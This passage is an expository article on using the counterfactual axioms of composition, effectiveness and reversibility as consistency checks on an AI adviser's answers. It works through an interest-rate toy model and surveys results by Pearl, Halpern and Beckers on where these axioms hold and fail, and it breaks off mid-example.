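# Axioms of Counterfactual Logic as Consistency Checks on AI Answers

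## Counterfactual questions and checking answers against one another

A counterfactual question asks what would have happened had something been different. Engineers ask such questions when they trace a fault, courts when they assign liability, and economists when they evaluate a policy. Nobody can look up the answer, because the alternative events never took place. But the true answers to related counterfactual questions must obey certain rules of causal logic and probability, whatever those answers are. An evaluator can use such a rule as a consistency check by asking an AI system several related questions. If the replies break the rule, at least one of them is wrong, and the evaluator can know this without knowing the right answer to any of the questions.

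The example used throughout is a central bank that raises its interest rate. Borrowing falls, and the economy loses jobs over the following year. An economist asks an AI adviser what would have happened to jobs if the bank had left the rate alone. Three variables describe the events. R is 1 if the bank raises the rate and 0 if it does not. B is 1 if borrowing holds up and 0 if it falls. J is 1 if the economy loses jobs and 0 if it keeps them. In the actual year R = 1, B = 0 and J = 1, and the economist wants to know what J would have been if R had been 0.

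### Why no later event settles the answer

The economist cannot check the adviser's answer by waiting, as with a forecast, because every employment figure that statisticians ever publish will come from the world in which the bank raised the rate. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. For a single unit, such as one patient or one economy, an observer can see the outcome with a treatment or without it, but not both. For example, a fourth grader who spends the year on a new arithmetic programme cannot also spend that year on the standard one.

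Holland described two ways around the problem, both of which rest on untestable assumptions. A scientist may assume that a unit stays the same over time. Someone who flicks a light switch and sees the lamp come on assumes that the room would otherwise have stayed dark, which is reasonable unless the lamp has been flickering by itself. The assumption is much harder to defend for an economy, because a later year with no rate rise will also differ in energy prices, wages and foreign demand. A statistician may instead compare average outcomes for treated and untreated units, but we can't tell from an average what would have happened in a particular case. Shpitser and Pearl's *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* observes that no experiment can reveal what share of the treated patients who died would have survived without the treatment, because nobody can both treat and not treat the same person.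 Some counterfactual probabilities can be derived from experimental data, and the paper gives a procedure for identifying them.

Central banks ask the economist's question about their own policies. The European Central Bank raised its rates by 3.5 percentage points between July 2022 and March 2023. *A model-based assessment of the macroeconomic impact of the ECB’s monetary policy* (Darracq-Paries, Motto and colleagues, 2023) used three economic models to estimate the past and future effects of its tightening. The average estimate was a reduction in inflation of about 2 percentage points over 2023–25, but the models' estimates differed substantially. The results also depended heavily on assumptions about expectations. In one model, the effect on inflation halved when people were assumed not to anticipate the bank's decisions.

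The disagreement remained two and a half years later. *Empirical benchmarks for ESCB models* (Bobasu, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2025) simulated a "no-tightening" path, using the interest rates that financial markets had expected at the end of 2021, and again found notable differences between types of model. (A Banque de France simulation put inflation without the tightening about 2 points higher in 2023 and 2.8 points higher in 2024.) To help judge which model to trust, Bobasu and colleagues also compared the models with more than 400 empirical studies of rate changes. The models built to fit past data closely came nearer to those studies than the models built up from households and firms that plan ahead. But this is evidence about rate changes in general, not an observation of the euro area in 2023 without the rise.

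### Structural causal models

On the usual account, a structural causal model determines whether an answer that nobody can observe is true or false. The model is a set of equations, one per variable, which together with the background conditions fix every actual and counterfactual value. *Structural counterfactuals* (Pearl, 2013) traces the idea to the equation systems that econometricians developed in the 1940s and 1950s. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) gives the current definition, in which a model has background variables that it does not explain, variables that it does explain, a function for each explained variable, and a probability distribution over the background variables.

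A toy model of the interest-rate example needs three background conditions. I is 1 if inflation is high, S is 1 if there is a slump abroad, and T is 1 if borrowers have tight budgets. The equations are:

- R = 1 if I = 1 and S = 0; otherwise R = 0. The bank raises its rate against high inflation, unless foreign demand has collapsed.
- B = 0 if R = 1 and T = 1; otherwise B = 1. A higher rate cuts borrowing when budgets are tight.
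- J = 1 if B = 0 or S = 1; otherwise J = 0. Either a fall in borrowing or a slump abroad costs jobs.

The letter u stands for one complete setting of the background variables, here one value each for I, S and T. Given u, the equations determine the values of R, B and J.

An intervention sets a variable to a value by replacing its equation and leaving the other equations alone. To set R to 0, one deletes the first equation and writes R = 0 in its place, whatever inflation and foreign demand may be. The notation Y_x(u) means the value that Y would take in background situation u if X were set to x. The economist's question is therefore about J_{R=0}(u), where u is the background of the year in which the bank actually raised the rate. Pearl gives a procedure in three steps, which he names abduction, action and prediction:

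1. Infer the background from what happened. Since R = 1, inflation was high and there was no slump abroad, so I = 1 and S = 0. Since borrowing fell after the rise, budgets were tight, so T = 1.
2. Intervene. Replace the equation for R with R = 0, and keep I = 1, S = 0 and T = 1.
3. Recompute. With R = 0, borrowing holds up, so B = 1. With B = 1 and no slump, J = 0.

In this model, J_{R=0}(u) = 0, so the economy would have kept its jobs without the rise. The evidence often leaves several backgrounds possible. The first step then assigns each a probability, and the answer is the total probability of the backgrounds in which the modified equations produce the outcome.

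Reasoning from effects back to causes belongs to the first step only. Setting R to 0 is not evidence that inflation was low, even though the bank normally acts when inflation is high. *Counterfactuals and Policy Analysis in Structural Models* (Balke and Pearl 2013, first published in 1995) illustrates this with a firing squad. A captain gives the signal, Bob and the other riflemen fire, and the prisoner dies. Would the prisoner have lived if Bob had not fired? Bob's shot shows that the captain gave the signal. The intervention removes Bob's shot but not the signal, so the other riflemen still fire and the prisoner still dies.

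### Setting a variable and observing it

Questions containing "if R were set to 0" and "given that R is 0" sound alike but can have very different answers. Pearl illustrates this with the Kennedy assassination. Most people accept that if Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did, but few accept that if Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have. In the first case, we still know that Kennedy was killed and suppose that Oswald didn't do it, while in the second we imagine history without Oswald's shot, so Kennedy might have lived.

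Numbers for the toy model show the difference. Suppose that inflation is high in half of all years and a slump abroad comes in one year out of five, independently of inflation. The bank then raises its rate in 40% of years and leaves it alone in 60%. All the slump years fall in that 60%, so they make up a third of it. The probability of job losses *given* that the bank left its rate alone is therefore one third. If someone *set* the rate to "no rise" in a year picked at random, the probability would be one fifth, the frequency of slumps. For the year the economist asked about, the probability is zero, because the rise shows that there was no slump that year.

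Balke and Pearl find the same three-way split in a model of the coffee market. If a government fixes the price of coffee at $7, expected demand is 6.4 units. If someone merely observes a price of $7, expected demand is 9.66 units, because a high price is a sign that people wanted a lot of coffee. If demand for tea was only 4 units before the government fixed the price, expected demand for coffee is 5.13 units, because weak demand for tea suggests that coffee was cheap and that people didn't want much of it. Balke and Pearl say that confusing a fixed value with an observed one matters for policy variables such as interest rates, because the people who set them respond to the state of the economy.

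The confusion can even reverse the ranking of two treatments. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a clinic where doctors reserve the better treatment for the oldest fifth of patients, none of whom recover. The treatment looks useless in the records, but if every patient received it, 40% would recover, more than with the other treatment.

An AI adviser trained on records of past years could easily reply "one third" to the economist. It could also reply "one fifth" if it considers the effect of a steady rate but ignores what the actual year revealed. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) distinguishes this second kind of answer from a counterfactual one in AI systems that generate video of traffic. The paper calls it a direct prediction when a system uses only the earlier footage and an alternative manoeuvre. To answer a counterfactual question, the system must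 also use the footage of what happened next, from which it can infer how the other drivers were behaving.

### The general form of a consistency check

The economist does not have the true equations of the economy, so cannot carry out the three steps to check the adviser's answer. But the economist can ask a second question and check whether the two answers are consistent. If the adviser says there is a 20% chance that the economy would have lost jobs without the rise, it might still say, when asked separately, that there is a 35% chance that borrowing would have held up and the economy would have lost jobs without the rise. These answers are inconsistent, because two things together are never more probable than one of them alone. The 20% may be too low, the 35% may be too high, or both may be far from the truth.

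Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, give the general form. Take questions x₁, …, xₙ with unknown true answers y₁, …, yₙ. A consistency rule states that if a relation P holds among the questions, then a relation Q must hold among the true answers:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) implies Q(y₁, …, yₙ).

In the example, P is "the second question is about the event in the first question together with something else", and Q is "the second answer is no larger than the first". The evaluator picks questions for which P holds and checks whether Q holds for the adviser's answers. If every answer were right, the answers would be y₁, …, yₙ and Q would hold, so if Q fails, at least one answer is wrong. When the questions are about probabilities, the true answers are the correct model's probabilities given the evidence stated in the questions, which must be the same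 for all of them.

Their example is a forecaster that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 football World Cup. To be consistent, it must also give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage, whether or not the first estimate was accurate. Counterfactual answers can also be checked against purely causal rules, mainly the axioms of composition, effectiveness and reversibility.

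The argument depends on the rule having no exceptions. If the true answers could satisfy P but not Q, a violation would not prove that any answer was wrong. Fluri and colleagues therefore used mainly strict rules, so that every violation of them is a real error, though this finds fewer errors. A single violation shows that a system is inconsistent, but for most rules it is very hard to show that a system never violates them.

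Software engineers faced the same difficulty earlier. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) deals with programs whose output is hard to check, such as one that finds the shortest route between two points in a large network. Its method is to run the program again on a related input. If every link works in both directions, the shortest route from x to y must be as long as the shortest route from y to x, so two different lengths reveal a fault. If some links are one-way, the lengths can differ, and a mismatch would not indicate a fault. Segura, Sánchez and colleagues, who trace metamorphic testing to this report, give a simpler example. Since sin(x) = sin(π − x), a tester can compare a program's values for sin(12) and sin(π − 12) without knowing the correct value.

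Fluri and colleagues regard their checks as a form of metamorphic testing for cases where the truth is beyond human knowledge, not just hard to find. The checks share a limitation with an earlier technique, in which a second program checks the output of the first. Chen and colleagues noted that an output rejected by that technique is certainly incorrect, but an accepted one may be incorrect too.

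### Consistency and accuracy

When outcomes are observed, accuracy can be measured directly. The usual measure for probabilities is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose the adviser gives an 80% chance that unemployment will rise next year and a 30% chance that the bank will cut its rate. If unemployment rises and the bank does not cut, the squared differences are (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09, and the Brier score is their mean, 0.065. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

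The economist cannot compute a Brier score for the adviser's answer about the year without a rise, because no one can observe the outcome. Researchers can compute Brier scores for the adviser's ordinary forecasts, however, and see whether systems that break more rules also have worse Brier scores.

An evaluator first needs to know how much of an AI system's error consistency checks can catch, since an adviser may be badly wrong and break few rules. The evaluator also needs to know whether a system that is consistent but systematically wrong passes them. The European Central Bank's three models show why this is a practical worry. Each computes its results from a single set of equations, so there is no reason to expect its answers to contradict one another. Yet the three disagree about how much the rate rises lowered inflation, so at most one can be right.

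## What composition, effectiveness and reversibility require

The equations of a structural causal model force certain relations among the answers computed from them. In the late 1990s David Galles and Judea Pearl named three of these relations composition, effectiveness and reversibility. All three hold in every structural causal model whose equations have exactly one solution, both before and after any intervention. Every model without feedback loops meets this condition, because one can compute its variables one at a time, causes before effects.

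The formulas below leave out the background situation u, which is the same throughout. In practice, the evaluator describes the same year in every question (R = 1, B = 0 and J = 1).

### Composition

Setting a further variable to the value it would have had anyway changes nothing else. In symbols:

If W_x = w, then Y_xw = Y_x.

Y_xw is the value Y would take if someone set X to x and W to w. By composition, if setting X to x already makes W equal w, then also setting W to w does not change Y. The old solution still holds when W = w replaces the equation for W, because W was already w and the other equations have not changed. There is only one solution, so Y keeps its value.

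An adviser might give these three answers about the interest-rate example:

1. If the bank had left its rate alone, borrowing would have held up (B_{R=0} = 1).
2. If the bank had left its rate alone, the economy would have kept its jobs (J_{R=0} = 0).
3. If the bank had left its rate alone and borrowing had held up, the economy would have lost jobs (J_{R=0,B=1} = 1).

The three answers are inconsistent, though each sounds reasonable by itself. By the first answer, borrowing would have held up anyway, so the third question describes the same course of events as the second and must have the same answer. An adviser might give the third answer because it associates high borrowing with a credit boom and a crash. That answer is the wrong one in the toy model, but composition alone shows only that at least one of the three is wrong and can't identify which.

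If the adviser had instead said that borrowing would have fallen even without the rise, its second and third answers could both be true. The third question would then describe a different course of events.

Composition also applies when there is no first intervention. If W was w, then setting W to w leaves everything as it was. *Comparing Causal Frameworks* (Ibeling and Icard, 2023) points out that statisticians call this special case consistency. It lets an evaluator mark some answers right or wrong from the record alone. For example, borrowing fell and the economy lost jobs, so if anyone had set borrowing to its low level, the economy would have lost jobs (J_{B=0} = 1). The three recorded facts fix nine answers of this kind, one for each way of setting one or two of the variables to their actual values and asking about another.

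### Effectiveness

A variable set to a value has that value, whatever else is set:

X_xw = x.

Effectiveness holds because the intervention replaces the equation for X with X = x. Asking "If the bank had left its rate alone, would it have left its rate alone?" is trivial, since any adviser will say yes. An adviser is more likely to violate effectiveness in the reasoning behind another answer. For example, when asked what would have happened without the rate rise, an adviser might reply that families would still have cut back because their mortgages had become more expensive. If the rise made the mortgages more expensive, the adviser has assumed there was no rise and then relied on its effects. The evaluator can expose this by asking a follow-up question about the same imagined year, such as what the bank's rate would have been at the end of it.

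The w in the formula allows a harder test. Suppose the evaluator asks about a year in which the bank left its rate alone and borrowing soared. An adviser may answer that the bank would then have raised its rate, because central banks often do so when borrowing soars. That answer contradicts the question's stipulation that the bank left its rate alone.

Such a test works only if the question makes clear which variable it sets. If R stands for a bank's rate decision in March, it is not a violation for the bank to leave its rate alone then and raise it in June. Ibeling and Icard give the example of a medical trial in which some patients do not take the drug they are assigned. Researchers use one variable for the assignment and another for the treatment taken, rather than concluding that an intervention failed to set its own variable.

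### Reversibility

Reversibility relates two variables that might influence each other:

If Y_xw = y and W_xy = w, then Y_x = y.

If setting W to w gives Y = y, and setting Y to y gives W = w, then Y = y also holds when neither variable is set. Any other interventions, written x, stay in place throughout.

The rule catches a pattern of answers that composition misses. An adviser might describe a vicious circle:

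1. If the bank had left its rate alone, borrowing would still have fallen and the economy would still have lost jobs (B_{R=0} = 0 and J_{R=0} = 1).
2. If the bank had left its rate alone and something had kept borrowing high, the economy would have kept its jobs (J_{R=0,B=1} = 0).
3. If the bank had left its rate alone and something had saved the jobs, borrowing would have held up (B_{R=0,J=0} = 1).

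By reversibility, the second and third answers together imply that the economy would have kept its jobs without the rise, which contradicts the first answer. Composition does not apply to the second and third answers, because each describes a case where a variable is set to a value it would not otherwise have had.

Halpern's *Axiomatizing Causal Reasoning* (2000) proves reversibility for all models with unique solutions. Suppose that setting W to w gives Y = y, and setting Y to y gives W = w. Both solutions then have W = w and Y = y, so both also solve the model in which W and Y are both set. That model has only one solution, so the two are the same. This shared solution satisfies the original equation for Y, which is kept when only W is set, and the original equation for W, which is kept when only Y is set. It therefore solves the model in which neither is set, so Y = y in that model too.

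Without feedback loops, reversibility follows from composition. One of the two variables must then come first in the causal order, and the later one cannot affect the earlier:

- If Y comes first, setting W makes no difference to Y. So Y_x = Y_xw = y.
- If W comes first, setting Y makes no difference to W. So W_x = W_xy = w. By composition, Y_x = Y_xw = y.

In the vicious circle, the adviser's answers imply that borrowing affects jobs and that jobs affect borrowing, which is possible only with a loop. The answers might then describe an economy that can settle in either a good state or a bad one. In that case, the equations do not have a unique solution and the axiom does not apply.

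Halpern (2011), in *From Causal Models To Counterfactual Structures*, noted that W and Y must be different variables, a condition missing from both the 2000 paper and Galles and Pearl's. Without it, one could infer that borrowing was high from the fact that it would be high if someone set it high.

Because the three axioms hold in every model without loops, programmers can also use them to test software that computes counterfactuals. *CausalProfiler* (2025) describes a program that generates random causal models for benchmarks and uses the axioms to check the program's counterfactual calculations.

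### The full list of axioms

Halpern's 2000 paper lists seven axioms, numbered C0 to C6:

| Axiom | Name | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Propositional logic | Every logical truth holds, such as "A or not A" |
| C1 | Equality | If X_y = x, then X_y is not any other value |
| C2 | Definiteness | X_y is one of the possible values of X |
| C3 | Composition | If W_x = w and Y_x = y, then Y_xw = y |
| C4 | Effectiveness | X_xw = x |
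| C5 | Reversibility | If Y_xw = y and W_xy = w, then Y_x = y |
| C6 | Recursiveness | If X₀ affects X₁, X₁ affects X₂, and so on up to Xₖ, then Xₖ does not affect X₀ |

There is also one rule of inference: from A and "if A then B", infer B.

C1 and C2 together require each variable to have exactly one value in each imagined situation. An adviser breaks C1 if it says in one place that the economy would have kept its jobs and in another that it would have lost them. It breaks C2 if it denies both. An adviser that is unsure can give a probability, to which other rules apply. C3 is slightly weaker than composition as stated earlier, since it only allows the inference from Y_x to Y_xw. Adding C1 and C2 allows the inference from Y_xw to Y_x. Suppose W_x = w and Y_xw = y, but Y_x has some other value. By C3, Y_xw would have that other value too, which C1 forbids.

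C6 rules out feedback loops. Here, "Y affects Z" means that setting Y changes Z in some background, perhaps with other variables also set. Variables can form a loop even when no two of them affect each other. Halpern gives an example with three variables in a ring, each with possible values 0, 1 and 2. Each variable is 2 if the next one in the ring is 1, and 0 otherwise, so each affects only the one before it. An evaluator who wants to know whether an adviser's picture of the economy contains a loop therefore has to ask about longer loops as well as pairs.

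### What Galles and Pearl proved and what Halpern proved

Axioms are sound for a class of models if they hold in every model of the class, and complete if they imply everything that holds in every model of the class. Galles and Pearl's *An Axiomatic Characterization of Causal Counterfactuals* (1998) proved that composition, effectiveness and reversibility are sound, but it proved completeness only for models with a known causal ordering of the variables. That proof used an extra axiom stating, for each pair of variables, that the later one has no influence on the earlier. If R comes before B and B before J, for instance, the axiom rules out any effect of jobs on borrowing. Halpern points out that Galles and Pearl's formal language had "and" but no "or" or "not", so it could not express C1 or C2, although their proofs relied on both.

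Halpern used a language with all three words and proved completeness without a given ordering, for two classes of models:

- For models without feedback loops, C0 to C4 and C6 are sound and complete. C5 is unnecessary because it follows from the others.
- For models whose equations always have a unique solution, C0 to C5 are sound and complete. These models may contain loops. For example, if X = Y and Y = −X, each variable depends on the other, but the only solution is X = Y = 0.

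A third theorem covers models whose equations may have several solutions or none. C2 can fail in these models, and Halpern needed a richer language that distinguishes what is true in some solution from what is true in all of them.

Later papers often shorten these results. *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (2023), for example, describes composition, effectiveness and reversibility as the "necessary and sufficient" properties of counterfactuals in any causal model. But the three axioms are not necessary in every causal model, because the proofs assume that the equations have a unique solution, and they are not sufficient without the rest of the list. An adviser that says yes to every question of the form "Would Y have been y?" satisfies all three, because each only requires more yes answers. But it also says both that the economy would have kept its jobs and that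 it would have lost them, which breaks C1. An adviser that says yes when effectiveness requires it and no to everything else also satisfies the three, but breaks C2.

The shorthand causes few problems when the notation already gives each variable one value in each situation, because C1 and C2 then hold automatically. An evaluator who asks a language model yes-or-no questions cannot assume they hold and must test for them.

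### Completeness as a statement about answers

The completeness theorem means that if a set of answers is consistent with all the axioms, some causal model makes all the answers true. Suppose no model did. Then "at least one of these answers is false" would hold in every model, and since the axioms are complete, one could prove it from them. The answers would then contradict the axioms.

Halpern's proof shows how to build the model. It starts with the adviser's answers and adds answers to all the remaining questions without creating a contradiction. It then takes the questions that set every variable except one and uses their answers as the equations. For jobs, these are the four questions about J with R and B both set. Finally, it shows that these equations reproduce all the other answers. This step relies mostly on composition, and reversibility rules out a second solution.

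Effectiveness leaves 27 questions about R, B and J open. Twelve of them are about one variable when the other two are set, and their answers give the equations. The answers to the remaining 15 follow from those equations, including what would have happened to jobs if the bank had left its rate alone.

"Consistent with all the axioms" is a stronger condition than it may seem, because an adviser can contradict the axioms without breaking any one of them directly. Suppose it gives only these answers:

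1. If the bank had left its rate alone and borrowing had held up, the economy would have kept its jobs (J_{R=0,B=1} = 0).
2. If the bank had raised its rate and borrowing had held up, the economy would have kept its jobs (J_{R=1,B=1} = 0).
3. If borrowing had held up, the economy would have lost jobs (J_{B=1} = 1).

To apply composition, the evaluator would need to know whether the bank would have raised its rate if borrowing had held up, which nobody has asked. But the answers are inconsistent either way. If the bank would not have raised its rate, the third answer must match the first, and if it would have, the third must match the second. The third answer matches neither, so no causal model fits all three.

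Ibeling and Icard prove the general result, assuming that every question has one answer and that effectiveness holds. A set of answers then fits a causal model with unique solutions exactly when it extends to a full set, covering every possible question, that obeys composition and reversibility. The answers already given may obey both axioms and still have no such extension.

The gap has consequences in statistics. When some people in an experiment don't take the treatment they are assigned, economists can still estimate the average effect on those who comply. They divide the assignment's effect on the outcome by its effect on the treatment taken. Ibeling and Icard constructed a family of cases in which this ratio is always 1/2, while the true effect ranges from 1/2 to 3/4. None of the cases breaks composition or reversibility directly, but only the one with a true effect of 1/2 fits a causal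 model. The others contain the same kind of hidden contradiction as the three answers about borrowing. The original derivation of the ratio introduced the missing rule as a matter of notation.

Halpern also showed that an evaluator checking a set of answers needs to consider only the variables the answers mention, provided that the models have no loops or at least have unique solutions. If an economy has 100 variables and the adviser has answered questions about three, the evaluator can ignore the other 97, because any answers about the three that fit some model of the whole economy also fit a model of the three alone.

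The second result is that deciding whether a set of answers fits any loop-free model is NP-complete when the number of variables can grow, so no known method is fast in every case. With only a few variables, a computer can try every possible set of equations. R, B and J allow only 4,096 for one background. *On Open-Universe Causal Reasoning* (Ibeling and Icard, 2019) extends the axioms to systems with no fixed list of variables, such as a radar screen that may be showing any number of aircraft, and shows that the problem remains NP-complete there.

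### Rules derived from the axioms

An evaluator can use composition repeatedly to build longer chains of questions. Add a variable H to the example, which is 1 if house building continues and 0 if it stops. The evaluator asks:

1. If the bank had left its rate alone, would borrowing have held up?
2. If the bank had left its rate alone and borrowing had held up, would house building have continued?
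3. If the bank had left its rate alone, borrowing had held up and house building had continued, would the economy have lost jobs?
4. If the bank had left its rate alone, would the economy have lost jobs?

Suppose the adviser answers yes, yes and no to the first three questions. The second answer implies that house building would have continued anyway, so composition allows the evaluator to drop that condition from the third question. The first answer implies that borrowing would have held up anyway, so the evaluator can drop that condition too. This leaves the fourth question, so its answer must be no. Each further step in the story adds one question and makes the contradiction harder to spot from any two answers alone.

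The argument about what the bank would have done also gives a general rule. If setting B to b gives the same outcome whichever value R is set to, then setting B to b alone gives that outcome too. The evaluator can test this with three questions, without asking what R would have been.

Composition also limits probabilities. In 20% of the toy model's years, the bank leaves its rate alone and the economy loses jobs. Setting the rate to "no rise" would have changed nothing in those years, so the economy would still have lost jobs. The probability of job losses with the rate set to "no rise" in a random year is therefore at least 20%. Composition doesn't determine whether the economy would have lost jobs in the 40% of years when the bank did raise its rate, so the probability is at most 20% + 40% = 60%. Bareinboim and colleagues use the same reasoning to derive limits for whole sequences of decisions.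 If an adviser answers 70%, it must be wrong. The observational figure of one third is also wrong, but it falls within the limits.

### What knowledge of the causal graph adds

In the long chain above, each question repeats all the earlier suppositions. It's tempting to leave them out:

1. If the bank had left its rate alone, borrowing would have held up (B_{R=0} = 1).
2. If borrowing had held up, the economy would have kept its jobs (J_{B=1} = 0).
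3. If the bank had left its rate alone, the economy would have lost jobs (J_{R=0} = 1).

The axioms allow all three answers to be true, even though they look inconsistent. The second answer may describe a year in which the bank still raised its rate but something else kept borrowing from falling. Perhaps leaving the rate alone would have led to job losses in another way, for example by weakening the currency and making imported materials more expensive.

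A causal graph can exclude that possibility. It has an arrow from one variable to another when the first appears in the second's equation. In the toy model, arrows run from R to B and from B to J, and no arrow runs directly from R to J. The rate therefore makes no difference to jobs once borrowing is set, so J_{R=0,B=1} = J_{B=1}. Composition and the first answer imply that J_{R=0} = J_{R=0,B=1}. So J_{R=0} must equal J_{B=1}, and the three answers conflict.

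The graph also reduces the number of answers needed to determine all the others. An evaluator who knows only that the causal order is R, B, J needs seven answers: one about R, two about B (for each value of R) and four about J (for each combination of R and B). With the graph, the evaluator needs only two answers about J, one for each value of B, for a total of five. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) calls such answers functional counterfactuals. They give the value of each variable for every setting of its direct causes, and all other counterfactual answers follow from them.

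A second kind of rule comes from the background conditions. If two variables share no background influences, and those influences are independent, their responses to interventions are also independent. Suppose that tight budgets are unrelated to inflation and foreign slumps, and that budgets are tight in half of all years. A rate rise would then cut borrowing in half of all years. In one year out of five, there is a slump abroad and jobs would be lost even if borrowing were high. Both responses must therefore occur together in a tenth of all years. An adviser has made an error if the probability given for both together isn't the product of the other two.

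Ibeling and Icard prove that both kinds of rule hold for every graph without loops. If the variables fall into separate groups, where every two variables in the same group share background influences and variables in different groups share none, the rules and the axioms together capture everything that the graph implies. The toy model meets this condition because a foreign slump affects both R and J, which form one group, and B forms another.

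Researchers now often combine composition with knowledge of the graph. *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits* (2025) sets out a calculus by Correa and Bareinboim with three rules that hold for any model compatible with a given graph. The rules cover consistency, independence and exclusion. Exclusion lets a researcher drop interventions that cannot affect the outcome. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) uses consistency and exclusion to find interventions that make no difference to a decision-maker's reward. An evaluator could use the same method to find pairs of questions that must have the same answer.

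These extra checks are only as reliable as the graph. If the rate also affects jobs by a second route that the graph omits, an adviser that knows this will give correct answers and still fail the check. An evaluator who uses only the axioms needs to assume much less about the economy, but has to ask longer questions and will miss contradictions like the one above.

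## When the axioms do not fit the question asked

The axioms assume that each equation gives its variable a single value, that the equations have exactly one solution, and that "if" means an intervention. An adviser can answer truthfully about a system with feedback or chance, or use "if" in another ordinary sense, and still break an axiom. The evaluator would then record an error that the adviser did not make.

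### Feedback with two stable outcomes

Suppose two rival states, North and East, copy each other. Each arms if the other arms and disarms if the other disarms. N is 1 if North arms and E is 1 if East arms, so the equations are N = E and E = N. They have two solutions, one in which both states arm and one in which neither does. An analyst who understands the rivalry gives four true answers:

1. If someone forced East to arm, North would arm (N_{E=1} = 1).
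2. If someone forced North to arm, East would arm (E_{N=1} = 1).
3. If someone forced East to disarm, North would disarm (N_{E=0} = 0).
4. If someone forced North to disarm, East would disarm (E_{N=0} = 0).

By reversibility, the first two answers imply that North arms when nobody forces either state, and the last two imply that it does not. This is a contradiction, although every answer is true. The proof of reversibility fails here because it assumes that there is at most one solution.

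Halpern gives a weaker rule that holds however many solutions there are. Suppose that setting W to w *might* give Y = y, that setting Y to y might give W = w, and that all the other variables have the same values in both cases. Then W = w and Y = y might hold together when neither is set. For the rivals, the rule implies only that both might arm and that both might disarm, which is true. But the evaluator has to ask about every other variable, which is practical only when there are few of them.

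Adding dates is usually easier. If each state responds to what its rival did the year before, the loop disappears and the ordinary axioms apply. If East armed in 2030, North would arm in 2031, but forcing North to arm in 2031 would not change what East did in 2030. Halpern suggests that adding time may allow a loop-free model of any particular case.

### Chance in the mechanisms

*Axiomatizations of causal reasoning under indeterministic causal laws* (Barbero, 2026) and *Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2024) study causal models in which an equation may permit several values. For example, a coin toss can give heads or tails, and a cannonball fired at a given angle will land somewhere within a certain range.

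Definiteness, the axiom that a variable has one of its possible values in each imagined situation, fails in these models. Beckers describes a patient who is certain to die without treatment but may recover with it. She receives no treatment. It is false that she would have recovered with treatment, and also false that she would not have. We can say only that she might have recovered and might not have. An adviser that rejects both "would" statements is therefore correct, even though it violates definiteness.

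Barbero and Beckers disagree about composition. Suppose Alice tosses a coin and it lands heads. Composition implies that setting "Alice tosses" to true changes nothing, because she tossed anyway, so the coin would still have landed heads. On Barbero's definition, the intervention starts a new toss, which could land tails, so composition fails. Barbero argues that an intervention cannot reproduce the actual world exactly, because it would give Alice's toss an outside cause in place of its natural ones. Only a "might" version of composition still holds: if W = w and Y = y might both hold after X is set to x, then Y = y might hold after X is set to x and W to w.

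Beckers keeps composition in full. In his models, whatever a mechanism did in its actual circumstances, it also does in any imagined situation with the same circumstances. Alice's coin landed heads when she tossed it, so it also lands heads in an imagined situation where she makes that same toss. He objects that Barbero's reading answers a different question, about what would happen if Alice tossed the coin again. Beckers's reading seems better for an evaluator who asks about a particular past event. Without composition, the recorded facts no longer settle answers such as "if borrowing had fallen, as it did, the economy would have lost jobs".

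The two agree about chance events that the supposition cannot influence. Barbero imagines that Bob tosses a coin and gets heads while Alice, on a distant planet, stands still. If she had jumped, Bob's coin would still have landed heads.

Reversibility is more robust than composition. Barbero proves that it holds in loop-free models with chance, even under his definition, where composition fails. But the "might" version can fail when the evaluator leaves the actual situation uncertain. Suppose we know that someone has pressed exactly one of two switches, but not which. If we pressed the left switch, both might be down, because the right one might be down already. The same is true if we pressed the right switch. The "might" version would then imply that both might be down now, which contradicts what we know.

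One could try to restore definite answers by adding a hidden variable for how the coin would have fallen. Beckers quotes the statisticians Dawid and Senn, who object that this makes sense only if the present state of the universe and the laws of physics determine the whole future. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) adds that even some simple models with chance cannot be extended to a deterministic model with realistic variables.

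The same problem arises when the question is about a language model's own output, because such models usually pick their words partly at random. Suppose a model answers "yes" to one prompt 60% of the time and to a reworded prompt 70% of the time, and "no" otherwise. It has just answered "yes" to the first prompt, and we ask what it would have answered to the reworded one. Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues that in general one should run the model on the new prompt, which gives "yes" with a probability of 70%. Other researchers use a method that favours replies close to the actual one, which here gives "yes" for certain because the rewording only made "yes" more likely. Beckers considers that method useful for some purposes but not as the general meaning of the question. An evaluator who assumes the first reading would wrongly mark down a model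 that answers according to the second.

### Closest possible worlds

Philosophers have mostly explained counterfactuals without equations. Around 1970, Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed an account in which "if A were the case, B would be the case" is true if B is true in the closest possible worlds to ours where A is true. Stalnaker assumed there is always a single closest world, but Lewis allowed ties, so definiteness can fail in his version even when no chance is involved.

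Composition and effectiveness hold on this account, as Halpern shows, but reversibility does not. His counterexample uses three abstract variables, which the two rival states can illustrate. Suppose that there has been no border incident and neither state is armed. Of the worlds with an incident, the closest is one where neither state arms, and the next closest is one where both do. All the others are further away. Three statements are then true:

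1. If there had been an incident and North had armed, East would have armed.
2. If there had been an incident and East had armed, North would have armed.
3. If there had been an incident, North would not have armed.

Reversibility and the first two statements imply that North would have armed after an incident, contrary to the third.

Galles and Pearl concluded that, without feedback loops, causal models place no restrictions on counterfactuals beyond those in Lewis's possible-worlds account. Halpern found that this holds only if the possible worlds also follow a causal order, so that setting a later variable never changes an earlier one. Under that condition, the two accounts agree on every statement in Galles and Pearl's language, including reversibility.

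He also found a mistake in their argument. They had set aside one of Lewis's axioms as irrelevant because it concerns suppositions containing "or", which their language could not express. But such an axiom can be needed to prove a statement that contains no "or". Add a third state, West, and consider these answers:

1. If North had armed, East would have armed and West would not.
2. If East had armed, West would have armed and North would not.
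3. If West had armed, North would have armed and East would not.

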